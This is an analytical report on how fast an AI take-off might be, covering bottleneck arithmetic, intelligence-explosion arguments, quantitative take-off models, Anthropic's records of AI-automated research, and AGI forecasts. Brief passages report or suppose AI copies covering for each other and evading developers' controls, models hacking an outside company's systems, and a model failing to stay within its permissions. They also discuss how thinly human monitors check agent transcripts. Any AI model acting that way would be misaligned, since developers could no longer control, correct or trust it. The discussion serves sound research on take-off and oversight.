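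In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) calls one version of this argument the speed explosion. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's short 1996 version, in which computing speed doubles after every two years of designers' work. Once machines do the designing, the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, and the third takes six months. All later doublings fit into the following six months. Chalmers notes that the laws of physics would eventually stop this, and that Yudkowsky no longer endorses the argument.

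A fixed delay would stop the speed explosion long before physical limits did. Suppose each new chip also takes six months to manufacture, however fast its designers think. Ten doublings then take about nine years instead of four, and every later doubling takes at least six months. Speed still grows exponentially, but it no longer grows without limit within a finite time.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, makes the general point about bottlenecks. If p is the share of working time that goes to tasks a machine can speed up, and s is how many times faster it does them, the whole project speeds up by:

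Speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

A machine that thinks a thousand times faster than a person would finish a project about 2 times faster if thinking takes half the person's time, 10 times faster if it takes 90%, and 91 times faster if it takes 99%. At 90%, a machine that thinks a million times faster would finish hardly any sooner. The remaining tenth might consist of running experiments, waiting for computers to become free, or getting a colleague's approval. Running more copies of the machine lengthens the wait for computers, because the copies need the same chips as their experiments.

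Two replies weaken this objection. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers progress that comes entirely from better software on a constant amount of hardware. This progress wouldn't require waiting for new chip factories, although testing new software still takes computing time. The other reply is that p isn't fixed. A researcher who can think for the equivalent of a year between experiments may choose better ones and need three instead of ten. She still needs some experiments if the answer depends on a fact nobody knows yet.

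If getting from human-level AI to superintelligence would take ten years at the ordinary pace of research, a tenfold speed-up would shorten the take-off to one year. That is too long to count as rapid in this report, but it is far from slow.

Running a mind faster also doesn't give it abilities it lacks. In the comments on *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, one reader worries about a group of human minds running a thousand times faster on computers. Another answers that he isn't worried about chicken minds at that speed, and asks whether an average person would take over the world if they lived to 75,000. A third reader points out that a long life and a fast mind are different advantages. A boxer with twice his opponent's stamina wins a long, even fight, while one who moves twice as fast may never get hit.

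### A threshold for generality

Thane Ruthenis gives an argument that needs neither fast chips nor copies, in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*:

1. A system is either generally intelligent or it isn't, with nothing in between.
2. A generally intelligent system can do things that no other system can.
3. At some point, training will produce the first such system.
4. That system's capabilities will then rise sharply.

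This argument depends on the learning algorithm, particularly universality. Ruthenis compares general intelligence to the property that makes a computer universal, which a machine either has or lacks. Any mind lives in a world much larger than itself, so it has to be able to form new concepts for whatever it meets. For example, a chess player thinks of a long series of moves as a strategy, and an economist thinks of many traders as a market.

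Ruthenis thinks language models lack this ability and only adapt in ways their training has prepared. If a user says a nonsense word stands for −1 and asks for 3 plus that word, a model answers 2. On Ruthenis's account, it has put a new value into a routine it already had. But Ruthenis says it's very hard to tell from outside whether a system below superintelligence is general. This makes the claim of a sharp boundary difficult to test.

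The history of computers shows how the first premise could be true and the conclusion still false. Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, designed in the 1830s but never finished, would have been universal if it had enough memory, but it would have taken minutes to multiply two long numbers. A machine can become universal in one step and still need a century of engineering to become fast.

Ruthenis accepts much of this. Equally general minds can differ in how much computation their general reasoning gets, how often they use it, how easily instinct overrides it, and how well they direct it. A jump in generality would therefore come slightly before a jump in capability. For example, people with modern-sized brains were hunter-gatherers for thousands of years before they built civilisations.

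Ruthenis still expects the gap to be short for AI. Developers already train models with enormous computing power, so the first general system might have far more than it needs and surpass people within a single training run. It would also start with everything people have written, whereas prehistoric hunters started with almost nothing. But this would require the new ability to take control of the system's existing knowledge and computing power almost immediately, and Ruthenis offers no evidence of how long that would take.

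*Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* considers whether one method can deal efficiently with all kinds of real-world problems. If so, general intelligence is compact, and improving the method improves performance on all of them. The alternative is that general ability comes from an ensemble of many narrow methods and a way of choosing or creating them. Progress in one field would then help little in others, so take-off would be considerably slower.

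The essay leans towards the ensemble, mainly because of how human brains work. Damage to one area can leave a person unable to tell faces apart but still able to recognise objects. Six-month-old babies distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. But the visual areas of people born blind can take over other tasks, such as reading braille. One reader suggests that people have a general process for making specialised ones. The author replies that improving such a process would mostly help a mind learn new fields faster, rather than make it better at fields it already knows.

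Needing an ensemble instead of a compact algorithm might slow software down less than it slows people. If there are 200 fields and each takes a year to learn, one mind needs 200 years, but 200 copies could learn them all in one year. Someone would then have to combine what the copies had learned without the losses that Yang and colleagues saw when they trained a model on science and then on mathematics. If that is possible, copying can partly make up for the lack of a compact algorithm.

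### Self-improvement

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. A machine that far surpassed people in all such activities could therefore design even better machines, and he thought the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Chalmers gives a more careful version, which runs roughly as follows:

1. People will build an AI system more intelligent than any person.
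2. When one designer is more intelligent than another, the systems it can build are more intelligent by at least the same proportion.
3. Nothing will prevent these systems from using their ability to build successors.
4. Each system will therefore build a better one, until one of them is superintelligent.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase. But if the first gain is 10% and each later gain is half the one before, the total gain never reaches 22%. Each system would still be more intelligent than its designer, but there would be no intelligence explosion.

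Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, describes the same question with a number, k, borrowed from nuclear physics. In a reactor, k is the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron. For AI, it's roughly how much further improvement each unit of improvement makes possible. When k is below 1, the total is:

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

If each unit of improvement produces k further units, one initial unit leads to a total of two when k is 0.5 and ten when k is 0.9. If k stays above 1, improvement continues until something else stops it.

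The time each round takes matters as much as k. The first human-made reactor, in Chicago in 1942, had a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes, because it relied on a small share of neutrons that arrive late. If all its neutrons had been immediate, its output would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k. Yudkowsky thinks an AI system could similarly improve quickly at first, for example by rewriting its own software or renting more computers, before it needed new chip factories.

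Thorstad doubts that returns would stay high, because good ideas become harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Research on computer chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving only because companies put far more people and money into the research.

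These figures show that problems get harder, but self-improving machines would also increase the effort put into solving them. A rapid take-off requires this effort to grow faster than the difficulty, and researchers use take-off models to estimate whether it would.

Thorstad also cites research in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because every 400 points of Elo multiply the odds of beating the same opponent by ten. A linear rise in rating is therefore exponential growth in those odds, which are also a reasonable measure of skill. Chalmers acknowledges that his own argument has the same problem, since the proportionality thesis can be true on one scale of intelligence and false on another.

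Chalmers supports the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. The difference in their ability to design things was fairly small, he says, but Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is one example from the very beginning of computing, when many discoveries were still easy to make. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. If so, greater general intelligence doesn't always bring greater skill at AI research, and a very intelligent machine might be an ordinary AI researcher.

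Thorstad's criticism is strongest against forecasts of growth by many orders of magnitude. He concedes that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". A system could probably be much better than people at most things without being a million times more intelligent, and it is unclear what "a million times more intelligent" would mean.

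### Whether the environment sets the pace

François Chollet rejects the idea that a mind can improve itself very far on its own. In the podcast clip *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, he says the usual argument treats building a better AI as one more problem for an AI to solve, and relies on an unstated definition of intelligence. In a summary of a 2017 essay, quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet argues that no intelligence is truly general. A brain is one part of a system that also includes a body, other people and a culture, and at present the environment limits people more than their brains do. On this view, a cleverer machine would achieve little more until its surroundings changed too.

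Francois Chollet mocked the belief that intelligence is a superpower that gives its owner almost supernatural control over its surroundings. Yudkowsky replied in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that this is a good description of a human from a chimpanzee's point of view. He also said that an AI system's abilities can grow quickly without any self-improvement, as the rapid progress in Go had recently shown.

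The chimpanzee comparison is strong evidence that brains matter, since early humans and chimpanzees lived in the same world and only humans built cities. It is much weaker evidence about the pace of take-off, because building those cities took thousands of years and many people, each adding to what others had left behind. A machine could learn from the results in a few months of training, but it might have to wait for new experiments to go further, as Chollet would expect. Go is an unusually favourable case in this respect, because the program could play as many games as needed inside a computer.

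The economist Robin Hanson expects progress to come from many separate improvements by many groups, so no single system would get far ahead of the rest. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this online in late 2008 and in person in 2011. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky describes a similar view, which he attributes roughly to Hanson, that the first human-level systems would do only a tiny part of the world's research, so growth would speed up gradually as they became cheaper and more numerous. Yudkowsky objects that people have never been able to use the gains from science to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. A machine could make similar improvements to itself, so past growth may be a poor guide to what would follow.

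A gradual take-off can still be very fast. Yudkowsky reports that Hanson predicts an economy that doubles every one to twelve months. If it doubled every month, it would be about 4,000 times larger after a year. They therefore disagree less about whether the world could change quickly than about whether one AI system could change it that quickly alone.

### Uneven abilities

An AI system doesn't have to be good at everything to speed up AI research. Chalmers shows that an intelligence explosion needs only one ability that improves itself. Suppose a system is excellent at programming and uses that skill to build systems that are even better at it. It may be bad at biology, but if the better systems can eventually build one that is good at biology, progress in biology will follow. Take-off could then begin long before any system is fully general.

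*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* gives a numerical example of a lopsided system that outperforms balanced ones. Each system has a score for social, spatial and scientific intelligence, and its power is the product of the three scores. The example assumes that the following systems would be equally hard to build.

| Scores | Power |
|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 1,000 |
| 20, 20, 5 | 2,000 |
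| 100, 5, 5 | 2,500 |

The most specialised system is the most powerful, but its weaknesses still greatly limit its power. Under the same formula, raising one of its weak scores from 5 to 10 would double its power, whereas adding five points to its best score would increase its power by only 5%. The scores are invented, so they show only that both can be true of the same system.

The case for a slow take-off is that research needs several abilities in sequence, such as choosing a question, designing an experiment and noticing when something has gone wrong, so one missing ability can stop the work. One reader of the essay points out that a person can supply the breadth that a narrow system lacks. But the person works at human speed, so if she does a tenth of the original work, the project can't go more than ten times faster.

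The case for rapid take-off therefore depends on whether AI research needs the abilities that AI systems lack. A system that can't recognise faces may still write better training software, but poor long-term memory is probably a much bigger handicap in a project that lasts months. Chalmers also allows that programming ability might explode without bringing much progress in science or in making peace. That would transform the software industry, but the system would not be superintelligent if it were still poor at most other things.

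### Values and trust

A capable machine might not want to build a successor. Bostrom argued that agents have a reason to protect their goals, which a more powerful system with different goals could threaten. Chalmers thinks the most likely reason for an intelligence explosion not to happen is a lack of motivation, or deliberate prevention by people or other machines. He says one system that strongly wanted to create successors would be enough to start the process if it came first. If it came later, other advanced systems might be able to stop it.

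Developers also have to decide how much work to trust a system with. Suppose 1,000 copies each finish one programming task an hour, and a person needs 20 minutes to check a task. Checking an hour's output would take about 333 hours of human work. If the developers trusted the copies enough to check only one task in a hundred, checking would take just over three hours. A system with cooperative values could therefore speed up research far more than an equally able one that might sabotage the work, but only if its developers had good evidence that its values were cooperative.

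Copies of one system start with the same values, which may make it easier for them to work together. But shared values don't guarantee cooperation, just as identical twins may each want to inherit the whole of their parents' house. Copies are also unreliable at checking each other's work, because they tend to miss the same mistakes and might cover for each other if they share an aim that their developers would reject. Distrust normally slows research, but it wouldn't slow copies that had learned to evade their developers' controls.

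The table lists the direction in which each difference would push take-off, and what would have to be true for it to do so.

| Difference | Effect on take-off | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Greater speed | Faster | Waiting for experiments, chips or people takes up little of the work |
| More copies | Faster | The work divides into parts, and there are enough chips for the copies and their experiments |
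| More thinking time | Faster | Hard research problems keep rewarding extra computation |
| Larger working memory | Faster | Seeing more at once leads to ideas that notes and searching would miss |
| Poor long-term memory | Slower | Research depends on lessons that stored notes can't preserve |
| Specialisation in AI research | Faster | Better AI research can repair the system's other weaknesses |
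| Weakness in a skill that research needs | Slower | Neither people nor other systems can supply the skill quickly |
| Cooperative values | Faster | Developers can tell that the values are cooperative |
| Uncooperative values | Slower | Developers notice, and their controls work |

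## Take-off models, research records and forecasts

Several researchers have tried to estimate how long take-off would last by putting numbers on speed, copying and research skill. Their models need values for things nobody has measured, such as how much better a machine's research ideas would be than the best human researcher's. So far, AI companies' records of their own work allow only rough tests of some of these values.

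### Coding and research taste

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) treats coding and research judgement as separate skills, so it allows for a system that is excellent at one and mediocre at the other. The model has three stages:

1. AI systems take over all the coding at a company that is trying to build AGI. This stage ends with an "automated coder", which could replace the whole coding staff.
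2. AI systems acquire research taste, the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. This stage ends with a "superhuman AI researcher", which could replace the human researchers too.
3. The systems improve themselves until they reach superintelligence, or until the improvement peters out.

The two skills contribute in different ways:

Research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

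Experiment throughput depends on coding and on the computing power available for experiments, and neither can fully replace the other. Extra coders also bring diminishing returns. Under the model's default settings, a hundred times as much coding labour produces only ten times as much useful work. Even unlimited coding would speed up research by a limited factor, because experiments would still need computers. The modellers are very unsure how large that factor is, and their 90% confidence interval runs from 2 to 201 times the ordinary pace.

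Research taste therefore matters most in the fastest take-offs. The model assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste. It extends the same curve beyond the human range, so every further 3.1 standard deviations multiply taste by another 3.7. A system 9.3 standard deviations above the median would have about 50 times the median researcher's taste, unless it was already near the limits that the model sets on taste. The group's evidence for the shape of the curve among people is a survey with 12 respondents, and there is no evidence for its shape beyond the best people.

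New ideas become harder to find as software improves, but if taste improves fast enough to outweigh this, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last, even without more coding or more computers. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity. It has a 38% chance of happening under the values chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the modellers. The simulations range from a take-off lasting months to one that stalls until the company gets more computing power.

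Lifland's version gives a 26% chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder in less than a year, and a 43% chance that it would do so in less than three. He raised these to 30% and 60% in his own forecast. The model leaves out the automation of chip production and of the wider economy, and he thinks a company with abundant AI labour could switch to research that needs less computation. He measures from the arrival of a system that can code as well as a whole staff but may still be poor at other things. A take-off measured from roughly human-level AI would start later and so be shorter.

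The forecast arrival date is very sensitive to modelling choices. The AI Futures Project's previous model, from April 2025, put full automation of coding about three to five years earlier. Most of the change came from modelling AI research differently, and less from new evidence. By spring 2026 the group had moved back towards earlier dates.

A single parameter can matter even more. The AI Futures model extrapolates METR's time horizons, which requires an assumption about how much harder or easier each doubling is than the one before. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing that assumption can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The note argues that time horizons are too poorly defined to settle the question, and that even rough estimates of how much AI speeds up work would narrow the range.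 Its own model is simpler because it merges coding and research taste into one skill. But this means it can't be used to predict how quickly superintelligence would follow, because superhuman taste drives the last stage in the AI Futures model.

### What ten times more computation buys

Greenblatt (2025), in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, starts at the point where AI systems have taken over nearly all the research at an AI company. He measures progress in effective computation, which counts better software as if it were more hardware, so a training method that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the computation is a tenfold gain. His median guess is that software would improve about a millionfold, or six successive tenfold gains, in the first year.

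A company could use each gain to run more copies, to run them faster or to make them cleverer. Greenblatt picks one plausible mixture.

| | At the start | Each tenfold gain | After six gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies running at once | 20,000 | 3 times as many | About 20 million |
| Speed compared with a person | 50 times | 1.25 times faster | About 200 times |
| Quality in AI research | Slightly below the best people | Up 1.2 standard deviations | About 6 standard deviations above the best |

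He rounds generously, since exact multiplication gives about 15 million copies. The initial 50 for speed is also a product of several factors, some of which reflect good organisation rather than faster thinking. He multiplies 5 for faster thinking, 3 for working day and night, 2 for better coordination and 2 for switching between models or varying the computation per task. The product is 60, which he rounds down.

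Quality is the hardest row to interpret. In a profession of two million people, the best person is about 5 standard deviations above the median. Rising another six above the best person would be a slightly larger gain than going from the median to the best. Greenblatt also tried using ranks, where each tenfold gain improves a system's rank by a factor of 20, such as from 2,000th best in the world to 100th. He thinks this may fit better near the top of the human range but is too slow beyond it. In Go, for example, he expects that the best program anyone could build now would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths.

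His estimate of 1.2 standard deviations comes partly from exams. GPT-4, with perhaps 10 to 30 times more effective compute than GPT-3.5, scored between 0.5 and 1.4 standard deviations higher on several admissions tests for American universities and law schools. Exams are better evidence than the correlation between brain size and IQ, which would suggest a gain of 2 to 6 standard deviations but is a poor guide outside the human range. However, exams mainly measure performance on questions with known answers, so a system that gains one standard deviation on a law school test may gain more or less than that at choosing experiments.

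Greenblatt checks the figure another way, using how long AI takes to cross part of the human range. Suppose AI systems took two years to go from the level of a company's median employee to that of its best few researchers, a gap of 3 standard deviations. If full automation then fits five years of ordinary progress into one, AI systems would advance by another two and a half gaps of that size in that year, or about 7.5 standard deviations.

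If the crossing had taken ten years, five years' worth of progress would add only half a gap, or 1.5 standard deviations. People who think the human range is narrow, as Yudkowsky does, should therefore expect a faster take-off than people who rely on the decades AI took to cross it in chess and Go. The rate of research during the crossing also matters. If research ran at triple speed during a one-year crossing, that year would count as three years of ordinary progress, so five years' worth would add about 1.7 gaps rather than five.

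It is less clear that Greenblatt's systems would be superintelligent after a year. The AI Futures Project requires a superintelligence to be twice as far above the best people as they are above the median professional, on virtually all cognitive tasks. In a profession of two million, the best person is about 5 standard deviations above the median, so a superintelligence would have to be about 10 above the best. Greenblatt's systems would be about 6 above the best after a year, and would need roughly another six months at the same pace to reach 10. Within one AI company, the gap between the median and the best researchers is only about 3, so the same systems would already be superintelligent at AI research. On these numbers, a take-off could be well under way in AI research while the systems were still short of superintelligence in other professions.

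### A model with one main number

Forethought's analysis of a software intelligence explosion depends less on the human range. It requires a point at which AI systems can replace human researchers, then tracks software efficiency on a fixed amount of hardware. The main number, r, is how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research doubles.

Suppose the systems do all the research and their software has just become twice as efficient. The same chips can now run twice as many of them. If r is 2, the next doubling takes about 1.4 times as much research as the last one did, because ideas have become harder to find. But twice as many researchers are working on it, so it takes only 71% as long. The general rule is:

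Time for next doubling = time for last doubling × 2^(1/r) / 2

If the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months, the time needed for a roughly thousandfold gain depends heavily on r.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Twice as long | About 510 years |
| 1 | The same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | About 3 years 2 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | About 1 year 8 months |

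Progress speeds up whenever r is above 1, but take-off can still be slow. With r at 1.2, ten doublings take over three years and amount to only three of Greenblatt's tenfold gains, which is a rise in quality of 3.6 standard deviations on his mixture. The results also depend on how long the first doubling takes. If it took one month, every figure in the last column would be a sixth as large.

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate returns like these from records of how quickly AI systems have come to need less computation for the same performance. The AI Futures Project prefers to estimate research taste directly, because it expects taste to drive any explosion. Its model also lets a company's supply of chips grow during take-off, while Davidson and Houlden's doesn't. Efficiency has the advantage that researchers have measured it, but they did so while companies were also buying many more chips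 for experiments. The same returns might not continue if the supply of chips stopped growing.

### When some of the work stays slow

*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives the sceptic's version of that worry. A company can only make its experiments so efficient. Beyond that limit, additional AI researchers wait for the same chips, and each new discovery tends to need more experiments than the last.

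Thorstad's bottleneck formula shows how much the slow parts of a project could limit its overall speed-up. Suppose a project takes a person 100 days, and a machine can do 80 days' worth of the work 50 times faster. The project then takes 21.6 days, 1.6 for the machine's share and 20 for the rest, which is about 4.6 times faster. Even if the machine did its share instantly, the other 20 days would limit the speed-up to 5 times unless that work were also reduced.

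If going from human-level AI to superintelligence would take ten years at the ordinary pace, a 4.6-fold speed-up would cut that to just over two years. Cutting it to three months would require a 40-fold speed-up. A machine that is 50 times faster would have to speed up about 99.5% of the work to achieve that.

The modellers' uncertainty about coding looks much worse when expressed as the share of research that coding can't speed up. If unlimited coding could only double the pace of research, that share must be half, whereas if it could make research 201 times faster, the share is only about 0.5%. The 90% confidence interval includes both possibilities, so automating all the coding might have rather little effect on the pace of research or a very large one.

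Lifland's point about switching to different research is the best answer to the sceptic. The share of work that is slow reflects how people do research now, when computers are often easier to get than good researchers. A company with millions of artificial researchers would have good reason to study questions it could answer with small experiments. Nobody knows how much AI progress such experiments could produce. The amount probably differs between, say, making a program run faster and finding out how a training method behaves at the largest scale.

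### Anthropic's records

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its own software in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). The share was in the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity.

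Staff estimates are lower. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people in its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that programmers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

Some of the extra code is also for work that people would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. That estimate overstates the time saved if the company would never have had a person make those fixes.

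Anthropic tests every model it releases by giving it a program that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

This 52 measures how fast the finished program runs, not how fast Claude works, so it doesn't belong in the bottleneck arithmetic. Anthropic warns in a footnote that the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original program was, and that it doesn't represent a speed-up in real training. The comparison between models is more useful because they all started from the same program. It shows very rapid improvement at optimising a program when someone else has set the goal and the way of checking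 it.

In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which reports the model's tests, Anthropic says the model's AI research abilities are comparable to those of Mythos 5. It concludes that Opus 5 "is not close to substituting for our Research Scientists and Engineers" and doesn't cross the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI. This is compatible with Claude writing most of the code, if coding was only part of what had limited research.

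Anthropic has seen bottlenecks of this kind. Once its engineers could produce much more code, reviewing it became the slow step. Claude now reviews changes too, and the company estimates that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Staff also had far more ideas and new projects than they could follow up.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure. *AI is now building AI* (Raj, 2026) reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude at least does large parts of the task under close direction. It was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

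However, the share of work that Claude leads doesn't measure how much Claude speeds the work up. If the tasks it leads once took 26% of the staff's time and now took none, and everything else took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times faster. The real figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with much of the rest, or lower, because people still spend time supervising.

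IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report in Chinese, explains that Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude investigated how staff did them and how much AI contributed, and a separate copy then rated the level of automation. This is another weakness of the method, because copies tend to make the same mistakes, so the second isn't much of a check on the first. The rise in automation since February is more convincing than the exact level, provided Anthropic rated both months the same way.

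All the figures in these records come from a developer that sells the model and sets the threshold for what counts as dramatic acceleration. The developer publishes results that count against it, which makes the records more credible, but outsiders can't yet repeat most of the measurements.

### Whether Claude has research taste

In the AI Futures model, research taste is the decisive skill, and Anthropic has tried to measure something close to it. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a person had taken an unhelpful direction, showed different models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared each suggestion with the person's choice. It rated Opus 4.5's suggestion better in 51% of cases and Mythos Preview's in 64%.

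A model's suggestion wins more easily when the person has just made a mistake. In a separate set of 127 moments where the person had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If both kinds of moment were equally common, Mythos Preview might win about 42% of the time overall. The test does show progress between models, since it compares them on the same moments. It is weaker evidence that models match researchers, and it covers only the choice of the next step in a session, which is a much smaller decision than what to spend a year on.

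Another experiment gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant doing no better than the weak supervisor alone, and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computation. They designed every experiment themselves, though people had chosen the problem and the scoring. The method they found didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models, so despite the high score, they had not yet solved the broader supervision problem.

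Anthropic accepts that choosing problems might matter most, and that current training methods might never produce good taste. But it argues that great insights are rare in AI, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, a system with mediocre taste could still speed up research considerably. This is plausible for the steady improvement of existing methods, but such a system would help less if the remaining obstacles need new ideas. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the AI Futures modellers, considers two such obstacles especially plausible: learning continuously on the job, and learning from as few examples as people do. He isn't sure that AI systems need either ability to speed up AI research dramatically.

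### Evidence from outside

Independent researchers have also found that AI agents can do the work without producing a worthwhile result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents research questions from two unpublished projects for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. The team reran one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome. Two projects are too few to estimate a failure rate, and people may judge work on their own questions harshly. Still, the test is much closer to real research than a task with a fixed score.

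Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied programmers more widely. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports their finding that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match. In the bottleneck arithmetic, making coding 2.8 times faster would make releases 1.3 times faster if coding were about 36% of the work of a release. Testing, design and decisions about what to build could easily account for the rest. Programmers may also have written a lot of code they never meant to release, in which case the 36% is too low.

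AI research may not have the same bottlenecks as commercial software, since a research team has to wait for experiments but doesn't have to win customers. The study's general lesson probably still applies: a large increase in one activity is little evidence of a change in final output unless that output is measured too.

### When developers don't trust their systems

The pace of take-off doesn't depend only on how capable AI systems are, because a developer may hold back a capable system if it behaves badly. Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (2026) that OpenAI paused some of its training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

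OpenAI later made a similar decision about a finished model. In September 2026 Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its permissions. A pause in training slows research inside the company, but shelving a public release doesn't by itself, because staff might still use the model. In a take-off that would otherwise last three months, even a few weeks' pause in training would be a large delay.

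Greenblatt expects this problem to get much worse during take-off. He thinks millions of copies, running at 200 times human speed and 6 standard deviations above the best people, would probably be impossible to control with the methods he has in mind, unless their developers already had strong AI systems they could trust. Control might be just possible with a great deal of human auditing if the systems were only 4 standard deviations above and developers also limited their speed and numbers. But the systems would then do far less work and often wait for people, so these safety measures would make a rapid take-off slower.

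Anthropic's monitoring suggests that people can check very little of what AI agents do, even now. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time in August 2026. Automated monitors check every action and flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, of which about 50, or one in 2,000, reach a person. The system might work well if the monitors are good at picking out the worst transcripts, but almost all of the checking is automated.

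Competition discourages developers from slowing down alone. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but that stopping alone would mostly change which developer is ahead. Some decisions about pace may therefore depend more on what a company believes about its rivals than on how its own models behave.

### How much breadth a forecast demands

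Forecasts of when general AI will arrive differ by decades, partly because they define it differently. On Metaculus, a website where people make and update predictions, the median date in July 2026 was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The weaker standard combines a conversation test with a few fixed tests and a video game. The stronger one includes harder mental tasks and a physical one, assembling a complicated model car from its instructions. A system could be excellent at AI research years before it could assemble the car.

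The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, requires much more breadth in mental work. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a system has to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert forecast was 2050.

That date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and the experts' median probability for this was 80%. Together, the two answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so the date by which the experts think AGI is more likely than not would be later than 2050. This is only approximate, because the two medians may come from different people. The Metaculus medians also come from a different group, so the 18-year gap between 2032 and 2050 can't all be attributed to the definition.

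A 2023 survey of AI academics avoids that problem, because it drew both answers from the same field. The AI Futures Project reports that the median forecast was 2047 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for machines that could do the same for every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two should arrive at about the same time. Most of the 69-year gap here must therefore come from how people react to the wording, and hardly any from a real difference in breadth. Respondents also gave very different answers when asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year than when asked for the year that matched a given probability.

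Forecasts from models also depend on what someone chooses as the end point. The AI Futures Project describes one method that extrapolates AI companies' revenue, then about $20 billion a year and growing about fourfold annually, until it reaches $100 trillion around the end of 2031. But nobody knows what level of revenue would mean that AGI had arrived. Davidson's earlier take-off model, which estimates the computation that AGI would need, gave a date of 2040 when he built it. With newer data on computing power and software, it gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

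In Greenblatt's reasoning, an early date for human-level AI tends to go with a fast take-off, because AI that reaches human level soon must have been improving quickly. But an early date can also result from a narrow definition of human-level AI, which makes take-off start earlier without making anything afterwards happen sooner. Someone who counts an automated coder as human-level AI will therefore expect an earlier and longer take-off than someone who waits for a system that matches professionals in every field.
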